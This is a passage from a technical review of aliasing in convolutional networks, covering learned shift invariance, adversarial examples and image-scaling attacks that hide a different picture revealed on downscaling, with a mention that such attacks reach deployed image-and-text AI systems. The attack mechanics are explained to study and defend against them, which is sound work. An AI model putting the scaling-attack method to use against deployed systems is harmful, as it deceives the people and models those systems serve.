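Training with random crops of up to 4 pixels almost eliminated the modified ResNet-18's loss of accuracy under shifts. Its accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 96.0% at every position, even though some of the test shifts were twice as large as any in training. For convolutional networks, even 1-pixel crops were nearly enough. The transformer CaiT needed heavier augmentation, which also distorted, partly erased and blended the images. This raised its accuracy at the center from 77.6% to 97.3%, close to ResNet-18's 97.7%, and made it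 robust to the test shifts. When Gunasekar removed the shifts from this mixture, CaiT still reached 95.1% at the center, but its robustness to shifts hardly improved.

These results seem to conflict with Azulay and Weiss's finding that augmentation helps mainly within the range used in training, but the experiments differed. Gunasekar changed only the position of the picture, while Azulay and Weiss also changed its size. Gunasekar also measured average accuracy, which can stay constant while individual answers change if the network gains as many correct answers as it loses. Finally, Gunasekar enlarged the bordered images from 48×48 to 224×224 pixels before feeding them to the networks, so a one-pixel shift of the original picture became a shift of almost five pixels. The enlarged picture also contained little fine detail that could alias.

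Learned invariance can also carry over to unfamiliar objects. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained VGG16 to recognize handwritten letters at one place on a black canvas, then tested it on the same letters across the whole canvas. A network trained from random weights got about 5% right, barely above chance, while one first trained on ImageNet got 84% right, although letters look very different from ImageNet's photographs.

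This worked only when the objects themselves moved during the earlier training. When Biscione and Bowers first trained the network on images in which each kind of letter stayed within its own ninth of the canvas, it did not generalize to new positions, even though every part of the canvas had contained letters. The experiment shows how much training can achieve, but it does not isolate the effect of aliasing, because the movements were large and VGG16's fully connected layers also hinder invariance.

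### How trained networks cope with aliasing

Training could make a network more stable by preventing aliasing or by teaching the network to work around it. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How convolutional neural networks deal with aliasing*, found evidence for the second. They trained a 20-layer ResNet to identify wave patterns in noisy 32×32 images, with 400 possible combinations of horizontal and vertical frequency. The network subsamples its feature maps twice, which makes many of these patterns indistinguishable within a single feature map.

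The network identified 99.2% of the patterns correctly even though more than half of the frequency components in its subsampled feature maps were aliased. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that it used differences between feature maps to tell the patterns apart, much as an audio encoder's many channels may keep two aliased tones distinguishable. Consistent with this, adding feature maps improved accuracy on noisier images, while adding layers did not.

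This experiment also provides evidence about shifts, although Ribeiro and Schön did not design it to. Each wave started at a random point in its cycle, which is equivalent to shifting the pattern by a random distance, often a fraction of a pixel. The network thus learned to give almost the same answers across shifts despite heavy aliasing. But all 400 patterns were in the training set, so the network may have learned only partial invariance.

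Ribeiro and Schön also examined a ResNet34 trained on ImageNet, at the seven points where it subsamples. They counted a frequency component as aliased if a frequency too high for the new grid contributed more than a tenth of the strongest component's size to it. About half of the components were aliased, and the share was almost identical for correctly and incorrectly classified images. It rose only slightly when they attacked the images with PGD. So a network can classify ordinary images correctly despite aliasing. However, they did not shift the photographs, and a network that classifies a photograph correctly in one position may misclassify it after a small shift.

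### Measuring equivariance layer by layer

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared the effects of architecture and training across hundreds of networks. Their measure, the Lie derivative, is the rate at which equivariance breaks down as a shift begins. Let Tₜ be a shift by a distance t. For a network or layer f and an image x,

ℒf(x) = lim (T₋ₜ f(Tₜx) − f(x)) / t, as t goes to 0.

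The formula shifts the image, applies f, shifts the output back and compares it with the original output. If f is equivariant, the two are equal and the Lie derivative is zero. When the output is a list of class scores, there is nothing to shift back, so the Lie derivative is the rate at which the scores change. To get a single number for a network, Gruver and colleagues square the size of the Lie derivative, divide by the number of outputs and average over many images.

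They also derived the error that aliasing causes. In one dimension, a wave of amplitude A whose frequency changes from n to n′ adds an error proportional to A²(n − n′)², so a wave that does not alias adds none. For example, subsampling by 2 turns a cosine at 3/8 cycle per pixel into a backward-moving wave at 1/8, so n′ is −1/8 and the difference is 1/2. For every pixel that the image moves, the false wave ends up half a cycle from where it should be.

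The Lie derivative also follows a chain rule, which makes it possible to divide the error among layers. If a layer h feeds into the rest of the network f, then

ℒ(f∘h)(x) = (ℒf)(h(x)) + J · ℒh(x),

where J describes how strongly f responds to small changes in its input. Later layers can therefore amplify an error from an early layer or weaken it. This suggests how training could make a network more stable without removing any aliasing: the later layers could learn to respond less to the errors.

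Gruver and colleagues applied this method to pretrained networks using 100 ImageNet images. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the initial division into patches contributed the most error, and the later nonlinear layers contributed the rest fairly evenly. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotations and other transformations as for shifts. Gruver and colleagues concluded that aliasing is the main source of the error, since it would disturb all these transformations in a similar way.

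Gruver and colleagues then measured the total error of 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate networks had lower total error, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly. Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, even though convolution has equivariance built in. They found similar trends when they measured prediction consistency under shifts of up to 10 pixels.

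Adding Zhang's blur layers to ResNet-50 reduced its error, but larger models, larger training sets and newer training methods could reduce error more. Changing only the training of ResNeXt-50, which is almost identical to ResNet-50, gave an improvement comparable to that from blur layers. One of the better training methods relied heavily on blending images together, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

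The learned equivariance was weaker on unfamiliar images. Every type of network had more error on test images than on training images, and still more on medical images, which are unlike anything in ImageNet. This fits Azulay and Weiss's account of partial invariance. Training on much larger collections, such as those used for CLIP and DINOv2, might reduce the problem because fewer images would be unfamiliar.

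### How data and architecture act together

The typicality results show which images are most at risk, but not that data alone cause the failures. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without strides, and atypical images caused no failures in it because a shift could not change its pooled features. Strides let a shift change these features, and training determines whether the change is large enough to alter the network's answer.

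It makes little sense to assign fixed percentages of the failures to aliasing and to the training data. Suppose a strided network fails on 30% of atypical images. Removing the strides could prevent all of these failures, and so, in principle, could training that covered such images thoroughly. If we credited each cause with every failure that fixing it would prevent, the shares would add up to 200%.

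Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that training data can be enough to make predictions equivariant under ideal conditions. If the training set contains every transformed copy of every image, the average prediction of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks that start from different random weights is exactly equivariant for every possible input.

The argument is simplest for fully connected networks that should be invariant. Their average prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on similarities between images. Shifting two images by the same amount does not change their similarity, so shifting only the test image has the same effect as shifting the whole training set the other way. Because the training set already contains every shifted copy of each image with the same label, this only reorders its images,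 and the sum stays the same.

The theorem does not extend to single networks. Gerken and Kessel point out that the individual networks in the ensemble are not equivariant, and most classifiers in use are single networks of finite width.

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, showed that learned invariance can be fragile. They trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits in three cyclically shifted positions. A network trained with augmentation reached 96.2% accuracy, close to the 96.6% of one with built-in invariance. But its class scores still depended on the digit's position, and its invariance deteriorated quickly as the researchers blended the digits with pictures of clothing. These networks had no strides, so subsampling cannot have been the cause.

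Moskalev and colleagues then penalized the network during training for any difference between its scores for an image and for a shifted copy. The invariance then held even when the test images changed substantially, although accuracy on the digits fell to 93.1%. Part of the network's stability under shifts came from its becoming less sensitive to input changes in general.

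## The view that aliasing helps adversarial attacks

A network that subsamples without blurring can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one. This happens by accident when an image shifts, but an attacker who knows where the strides are could cause it deliberately. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba hypothesize that adversarial perturbations work partly because the network's subsampling turns faint pixel noise into false features.

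### How fine noise becomes a coarse signal

In this example, every pixel in a row is gray, with the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 2. The attacker adds ε to the pixels at even positions and subtracts it from those at odd positions. In the last row of the table, the blur wraps around at the ends.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
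| Attacked | 102 | 98 | 102 | 98 | 102 | 98 | 102 | 98 |
| Attacked, then subsampled by 2 | 102 | | 102 | | 102 | | 102 | |
| Attacked, then blurred with [1, 2, 1]/4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average of any two neighbors is still 100, so the row looks the same from a normal viewing distance. But subsampling by 2 keeps only the raised pixels, so later layers receive a uniformly brighter row. With any other row of pixels, every kept value also rises by ε. The alternation is a wave at 1/2 cycle per sample, and subsampling by 2 aliases it to frequency zero, which is a constant.

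The filter [1, 2, 1]/4 replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbor. At a raised pixel, the noise contributes −ε/4 + ε/2 − ε/4 = 0. At a lowered pixel, the signs are reversed and the sum is again 0. A network that applies this blur before the stride therefore removes the alternating noise completely.

The filter only partly removes other fine patterns. It multiplies a wave of frequency ω by (1 + cos ω)/2, which is zero for the alternation, about 0.15 at 3/8 cycle per sample, and 0.5 at 1/4 cycle per sample, the Nyquist frequency of the new grid. An attacker could therefore switch to a slightly coarser pattern, though with less effect.

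### What the attacker gains

The uniform offset alone does not show that aliasing makes a network weaker. Under an L∞ bound of ε, an attacker could produce the same offset by adding ε to every pixel, and blurring would not remove it. The alternating version is harder to see, but visibility does not affect robust accuracy as long as the perturbation stays within the bound.

Under an L2 bound, discarding pixels helps the attacker. A stride of 2 in both directions keeps one pixel in four. If the next layer reads only those pixels, raising them by ε has the same effect as raising every pixel by ε, but the change has half the L2 norm. The attacker can therefore change the kept pixels twice as much within the same bound.

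The output does not depend on the discarded pixels, so the attacker can also set them to whatever hides the change best. For example, if the attacker lowers each of the three discarded pixels in each 2×2 block by ε/3, the block's average stays the same.

Under an L∞ bound, aliasing helps an attack when a filter responds to differences between neighboring pixels, as edge detectors do. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. Adding ε everywhere doesn't change these differences, but the alternating noise changes them by −2ε, +2ε, −2ε and so on. With a stride of 2, only the −2ε changes remain, as if brightness fell steadily across the whole picture.

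A real slope this steep would fall by 446ε across 224 pixels. In the example, that is 892 gray levels, more than three times the range from white to black. A smooth perturbation within the bound can add a total fall of only 2ε. Aliasing thus makes faint noise look like a large structure that no equally faint smooth change could produce. A blur before the stride would remove the false slope.

Real layers leave the attacker less freedom than these examples suggest. A 3×3 window with a stride of 2 reads every pixel, so the discarded values are entries in a feature map, which the attacker can only change indirectly. A layer also applies many filters. The first layer of a standard ResNet turns about 150,000 pixel values into about 800,000 outputs, so there may be no change to the image that leaves all the kept values untouched. The attacker's advantage then depends on how much more strongly the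 layer amplifies some small changes than others. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) develops a mathematical theory of this amplification for the linear part of strided layers, links aliasing to numerical stability, and suggests suppressing aliasing during training.

### The correlation between aliasing and robustness

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper looked for a connection between aliasing and vulnerability to adversarial attacks in trained networks (*Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks*, 2022). *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (Grabinski, 2025) describes this line of work in more detail.

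Their measure compares a strided layer's output with the output it would have had without aliasing. They run the layer's convolution with a stride of 1 and compute the spectrum of the resulting feature map. Then they cut away every frequency that the coarser grid cannot represent, which leaves an alias-free spectrum of the right size. The measure adds up the absolute differences between this spectrum and that of the layer's actual output:

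AM = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Gₖ − Hₖ‖₁,

where Gₖ is the alias-free spectrum of feature map k, Hₖ is the actual one and K is the number of feature maps. If the layer does not alias, AM is zero.

They applied the measure to CIFAR-10 networks with two architectures, WideResNet-28-10 and PreAct ResNet-18. They compared adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, with two WideResNets and one ResNet that had ordinary training. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes a version of PGD.

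The ordinary networks had a robust accuracy of zero and much more aliasing than the adversarially trained ones. The correlation between aliasing and robust accuracy ranged from −0.77 to −0.97 at the four places where the WideResNet subsamples. Most adversarially trained ResNets had less aliasing in the second and third groups of layers, but not in the fourth. Grabinski suggests that the sparse features of deep layers may be harder to disturb.

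These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the networks fall into two clusters. The ordinary networks have no robustness and a lot of aliasing, while the adversarially trained ones have some robustness and less aliasing. Two clusters like these produce a strong correlation even if aliasing and robustness are unrelated within each cluster.

A further comparison of ResNets trained in seven ways allows models within the robust cluster to be compared. One of the training schemes comes from Rice and colleagues' work on overfitting. "Free" adversarial training reduces computation by using each gradient calculation both to attack the image and to update the weights. The aliasing figures are for the second group of layers.

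| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| FGSM | 7.1% | 9.3 |
| FGSM, stopped early by a PGD test | 39.8% | 6.1 |
| Scheme by Rice and colleagues | 46.7% | 4.0 |
| Free adversarial training | 48.1% | 5.6 |
| FGSM, stopped early by the aliasing measure | 52.4% | 5.8 |
| PGD | 56.4% | 6.3 |

The two networks with little or no robustness have the most aliasing. Among the other five, less aliasing does not go with more robustness. The most robust network has the most aliasing of the five, and the one with the least aliasing ranks fourth in robustness. Five networks are too few to rule out a relationship, but the strong correlation mainly reflects the difference between networks where adversarial training succeeded and those where it failed or was not used.

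The FGSM row shows such a failure. Training on one-step attacks takes little compute, but partway through, a network can suddenly lose its resistance to PGD, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Grabinski found that aliasing rose sharply at the same time, after 60 to 70 passes through the training data in a WideResNet and about 180 in a ResNet. This comparison is more informative than the one between separately trained networks, because the architecture and training images stay the same while robustness collapses.

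Aliasing rose regularly enough to be used to decide when to stop training. Grabinski stopped once it exceeded its running median by 33%. In five training runs, thresholds between 30% and 35% gave the same stopping point as a direct PGD test. Since the two rules agreed, the difference between 52.4% and 39.8% in the table probably comes more from other differences between the training runs than from the choice of rule.

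### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Adversarial training penalizes a network for responding to faint noise. The network can reduce that response by learning filters that weaken high frequencies, which also reduces aliasing. The lower aliasing could then be a by-product, and the network might be just as robust with no strides. The same explanation works for catastrophic overfitting, since a sudden return of sensitivity to fine patterns would both raise aliasing and lower robustness.

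Adversarially trained networks might score lower on this measure partly because their feature maps are weaker. The measure sums absolute differences without dividing by the overall strength of the feature map, so halving every value would halve the measure even though the aliased share stayed the same. Grabinski notes that the sharp frequency cutoff can add ripples to the alias-free version, which makes it an imperfect reference.

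A better test is to change the subsampling method directly. Grabinski did this with small networks for handwritten digits, which differed only in how they subsampled. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Subsampling | Aliasing, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Aliasing, FGSM training | Robust accuracy, FGSM training |
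|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 8.9 | 0% | 9.2 | 55.0% |
| Max-pooling | 29.1 | 0% | 11.5 | 25.1% |
| Average pooling | 18.5 | 0% | 16.8 | 55.9% |

With ordinary training, aliasing varied by a factor of three but robust accuracy was always zero, although such a strong attack could have hidden real differences. With FGSM training, average pooling had the most aliasing and, narrowly, the highest robust accuracy. But the standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was 39 percentage points for strided convolution and 36 for average pooling, probably because some runs suffered catastrophic overfitting. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes a causal role for aliasing.

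Grabinski also trained a fully connected network of similar size, which does not subsample. It classified 97.7% of clean digits correctly and none under attack. At smaller perturbations, it was less robust than the convolutional network, which does subsample. Attacks can therefore succeed without subsampling, so aliasing is at most one of several causes of their success.

Ribeiro and Schön argue in *How convolutional neural networks deal with aliasing* that aliasing is not the main cause of adversarial fragility, because PGD barely raised the share of aliased components in their ResNet34. But an attack could change the strength or sign of existing aliased components without changing their number. Neither this experiment nor Grabinski's correlation can show how the same attacks would perform without aliasing.

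### Image resizing, a case with a known cause

Researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit aliasing before an image reaches the network. Photographs are usually larger than a network's input, so a program resizes them first. Someone can alter a large photograph so that it looks normal at full size but becomes a completely different picture when the program shrinks it.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced these image-scaling attacks to resizing methods that read only a few of the source pixels. A resizing program computes each new pixel as a weighted average over a small window of the source image. If the window is σ pixels wide and σ pixels high, and the image shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, the program reads at most a fraction (σ/β)² of the source pixels.

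When an image shrinks by a factor of 4 on each side, a scaling window one pixel wide uses at most 1/16 of the original pixels, and a window two pixels wide uses at most 1/4. An attacker who controls these pixels controls the small image, while the remaining pixels keep the large one looking normal. Quiring and colleagues describe this as "targeted aliasing".

Preventing the attack requires a window that widens as the shrinking factor grows, so that σ is at least β and every source pixel affects the result. Area scaling does this by averaging all the pixels in each block with equal weight. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, the image library Pillow also widened its windows for every method except nearest-neighbor scaling, which copies single pixels. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows for several common methods.

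Quiring and colleagues tested this defense with 36 people, who looked at altered photographs and named what they saw. With the fixed windows of OpenCV and TensorFlow, most of the hidden pictures went unnoticed when the image shrank by a factor of more than 5. With Pillow's wide windows, the participants always noticed them. They also designed attacks specifically against area scaling. These attacks still controlled the small picture, but they overwrote so much of the large one that the hidden picture was visible every time. Resizing that weighs all pixels therefore prevents attackers from hiding the picture.

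*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a disclosure by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that some deployed systems that process both images and text still had this weakness.

The evidence that aliasing plays a causal role is much stronger for attacks on image resizing than for attacks on networks. A resizing program has no learned weights, and researchers can change the width of its window while keeping everything else the same. When they do, the attack stops working as intended.

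The comparison with networks has limits, though. In an image-scaling attack, the network may correctly classify the picture it receives. The attacker may also change a few pixels by large amounts, which an ordinary L∞ bound forbids. And most strided layers already satisfy σ ≥ β, because a 3×3 window with a stride of 2 skips no positions. One exception is the shortcut connections of a ResNet, which carry a feature map past a group of layers. When they subsample, they typically use a 1×1 window with a stride of 2, so they read only one position in four.

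A network can also alias even when it reads every pixel. Area scaling is a low-pass filter because it averages its pixels with equal positive weights. But a learned filter may have negative weights and respond most strongly to fine patterns, like the difference filter that turned alternating noise into a false slope.

Safe resizing does not protect the network that receives the resized image. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most defenses for resizing become ineffective when an attacker exploits weaknesses in the resizing step and the network together.

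### What the view predicts

If attacks depend on aliasing, they should use frequencies above the Nyquist limit of later layers, since only those frequencies can alias. In a ResNet-50 with a 224×224 input, that limit is 1/4 cycle per pixel after the first stride and 1/64 in the final 7×7 feature maps. Even stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, which look coarse to a person, are too fine for the 7×7 maps to represent.

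The prediction is easy to satisfy by chance because the final grid can represent only about 1 in 1,000 of the image's frequency components. Almost all the energy of purely random noise also lies above the grid's limit, so finding high frequencies in an attack is weak evidence that aliasing helps it. Stronger evidence would be that attacks concentrate on the frequencies a particular network aliases, and that they change when its strides change.

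Removing the aliasing should also raise robust accuracy, even without adversarial training. A fair test has to separate this effect from the effect of blurring, which weakens fine noise even in a network that never subsamples. Because aliasing rises sharply during catastrophic overfitting, *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) predicts that networks that subsample without aliasing will be more stable under FGSM training.

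## The view that adversarial weakness has other causes

Attacks also succeed against networks that never subsample, such as Grabinski's fully connected network. Earlier researchers attributed this weakness to the way a network adds up many small changes, to patterns in the training images, or to shift invariance, the property that aliasing disturbs.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and chooses a class according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. If the weights are w and the image is x, an attacker who adds a perturbation η changes the total from w·x to w·x + w·η.

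Under an L∞ bound of ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative one. This perturbation is η = ε sign(w), and it changes the score by

w · (ε sign(w)) = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

For example, let w = (0.5, −1, 0.25, −0.25) and ε = 0.1. The perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and the changes to the four pixels raise the score by 0.05, 0.1, 0.025 and 0.025. The total is 0.2, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

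If an attack shifts each of n pixel values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, a linear classifier's score changes by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. The effect on the score grows with n, even though the bound on each pixel stays the same. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, so if every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the attack changes the score by 5.9. Noise of the same strength with random signs mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by only about 0.015. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under equally faint noise that matches the signs of its weights.

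Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This classifier has one weight per pixel and no strides, so aliasing did not contribute to the failure.

Many deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances, which is why a single FGSM step can succeed. With the same ε of 0.25, FGSM fooled a deeper network on 89.4% of digits. Training on digits with random noise of ±ε lowered this error rate only to 86.2%, while adversarial training on a larger version of the network lowered it to 17.9%.

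*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, however many dimensions the images have. Adding dimensions does not by itself make an attack easier. If every pixel is replaced with four identical copies, each given the original weight, the attack changes the score four times as much, but the clean image's score is also four times as large. If the threshold grows in proportion, the attacker needs the same ε. The required ε depends on how far the clean score lies from the threshold, relative to ‖w‖₁.

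Aliasing can make this ratio worse. Suppose a later layer adds up the outputs of the earlier filter, which subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, along a row of 224 pixels. With a stride of 1, only the last pixel minus the first remains, so ‖w‖₁ is 2. With a stride of 2, nothing cancels and the combined weights alternate between −1 and +1, so ‖w‖₁ is 224. The linear account therefore explains how small changes accumulate in any network, with or without strides, while aliasing could be one reason why a particular network has weights that let them accumulate.

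### Predictive patterns that are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even when an attacker alters every image, within the allowed bound, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but not robustly useful.

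Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. On this view, an attacker succeeds by changing the texture.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabeled the image with that class. A picture of a dog with faint noise might now be labeled "cat", which a person would call a mistake. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

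In one version, they gave each image a random target. In the other, they chose the target based on the image's original class, so that, for instance, every dog image got the target "cat". Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
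| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, targets set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because everything a person can see in those training images suggests the wrong class. This result also answers the concern that, in the random version, the attack might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Gabriel Goh, whose analysis Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that such leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy.

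This is strong evidence against the idea that attacks only exploit a flaw in the architecture. Suppose they worked purely by adding noise that a stride turns into a false coarse pattern. The new network could learn to associate this noise with the label "cat", but clean photographs of cats do not contain it, so the network's accuracy on the test set would stay near 10%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

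However, a pattern can be both predictive and aliased. Fine fur may help identify cats even if a strided layer passes it on as a coarser pattern, and Ribeiro and Schön's network learned to make good use of aliased signals. Removing the aliasing would change how the network processes the fur, but using the fur would still improve its accuracy.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a replacement for each training image. They adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's late features matched those for the training image, then gave it the training image's label. A new network trained on the replacements without adversarial training had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's features, the new network did well on clean images but had almost no robustness.

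So the same kind of strided network can be robust or fragile depending on its training images. Aliasing could still play a part, because training on the altered images may have made the network less likely to learn filters that respond to fine patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also use non-robust features to explain why an attack on one network often fools another. They trained five architectures on the relabeled images made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Aliasing could explain transfer alone, because nearly all image networks subsample, but it less easily explains why transfer varies with what each architecture learns from the perturbations.

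Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Attacks that depend purely on aliasing could belong in this group. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the usefulness of non-robust features more generally, arguing that truly useful features should also be enough to learn good general-purpose representations of images.

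### Shift invariance as a source of weakness

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that making a classifier less fragile to shifts can make it more fragile to adversarial attacks. They first prove that a linear classifier that gives the same answer for every cyclic shift of an image can separate classes only by their mean brightness.

The proof averages the score over all d cyclic shifts of an image with d pixels. Each pixel value is multiplied by each weight exactly once across these shifts, so the average score is (Σw)(Σx)/d, which depends on the image only through the sum of its pixels. If all the shifts of an image lie on the same side of the boundary, so does their average. Two images with the same pixel sum have the same average score, so they cannot be in different classes.

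In their example, each class has one image. One image has a white dot (value 1) and the other a black dot (value −1), both on a gray background (value 0). If the classifier doesn't have to be invariant, the best linear classifier uses only the pixel where the dot is. The images are an L2 distance of 2 apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them.

A shift-invariant linear classifier has to weight all pixels equally. With weights of 1/√d, so that w has length 1, the scores are 1/√d and −1/√d, and the gap between the classes (the margin) shrinks from 2 to 2/√d. In a 28×28 image, √d is 28 and the margin is about 0.07. An attacker can make the white-dot image a borderline case by subtracting only 1/784 from every pixel.

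Singla and colleagues proved that infinitely wide two-layer networks learn these boundaries for the two dots. A fully connected network behaves like the unrestricted classifier, and a convolutional network with global average pooling behaves like the shift-invariant one. Ordinary trained networks came close to both predictions.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and a nonlinear one can be shift-invariant without having a tiny margin. Consider a rule that adds an image's largest and smallest pixel values and labels the image "white" if the sum is positive. This rule is exactly shift-invariant, but the smallest successful attack on it is an L2 change of about 0.71, regardless of image size. That attack halves the white dot's pixel value and adds an equally strong black dot elsewhere. However, training may well produce a nearly linear boundary.

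An experiment by Singla and colleagues with artificial signals supports this reading. In the first dataset, the two classes consisted of random signals at right angles to each other. In the second, one class contained waves with odd frequencies and the other contained waves with even frequencies. The table gives the average L2 change that an attack needed, with 50 signals per class.

| Signals | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant convolutional network |
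|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

The shift-invariant network was less robust on the random signals but more robust on the waves. All the waves have a mean of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate them. Singla and colleagues suggest that invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies of the training signals spread over many more dimensions than the originals. Shifting a random signal has this effect, while shifting a wave only produces another mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency.

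Their cleanest test on real images used handwritten digits and networks with a single convolutional layer, whose filters were as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. More cyclic padding lets each filter be applied at more positions, which makes the network more invariant. Consistency rose from 18% without padding to 98% with the most padding, while robustness to PGD fell.

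In the comparisons between standard architectures, the more consistent networks were not more robust either. On CIFAR-10, consistency was 35% for AlexNet and 29% for a fully connected network, compared with more than 75% for the ResNets. The two less consistent networks were less accurate on clean images, but they lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet had a consistency of 78% and the other convolutional networks more than 85%, and AlexNet was again more robust to strong attacks. Two vision transformers with consistencies of 78% and 84% were much more robust than two ResNets with 87% and 88%.

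These architectures differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that invariance is the cause. The results also fit poorly with a simple version of the aliasing view. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4 and the transformers begin with strides of 16 and 32, yet both were more robust than ResNets, whose first stride is 2.

A defender of the aliasing view can reply that all this concerns invariance, which a network may lack for reasons unrelated to aliasing. This is true of the padding test, which involved no subsampling, and of fully connected networks, which are not invariant even though they never subsample.

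But the two properties are not independent, because removing all aliasing from a network with global pooling makes it fully invariant to cyclic shifts. Extending the dot example to strided networks shows a possible drawback of this. A network with a total subsampling factor of 32 and cyclic padding is guaranteed to be invariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. A linear classifier with the same limited invariance can put all its weight on the 49 positions that a dot can reach through such shifts in a 224×224 image.

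| Required invariance | Pixels with weight | Margin between the two dots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Shifts by multiples of 32 | 49 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| All cyclic shifts | 50,176 | 2/224 ≈ 0.009 |

In this example, subsampling makes the classifier 32 times more robust, the opposite of what the aliasing view predicts. The advantage disappears if the training set contains dots at every position, because the strided classifier must then learn full invariance anyway. Real training sets contain objects in many positions, and most of the standard convolutional networks that Singla and colleagues compared on ImageNet already had consistency above 85%. Removing aliasing would therefore add far less invariance than the padding test did, and any loss of robustness would probably be smaller.

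### How far data and compute have raised robust accuracy

If fragile but predictive patterns are a major cause, better training should help even when the architecture keeps its strides, though it may take a lot of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, in a simple statistical model, learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of network. The size of this gap depends on the data distribution, according to *It Is All About Data* (2023), which surveys later work.

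The CIFAR-100 leaderboard on RobustBench shows how much robust accuracy has risen within one architecture. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All three networks below are adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16s, and the attacks change each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Year | Additional training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 30.0% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 34.6% |
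| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 42.7% |

Training methods also improved during those years, so the extra images do not deserve all the credit. The subsampling factor did not change.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached a robust accuracy of 73.7% on CIFAR-10 under the same bound, with 93.7% on clean images. They supplemented the dataset's 50,000 training images with 300 million synthetic ones from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, and used one original for every seven synthetic images in training. Another of their networks was trained only on synthetic images and still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

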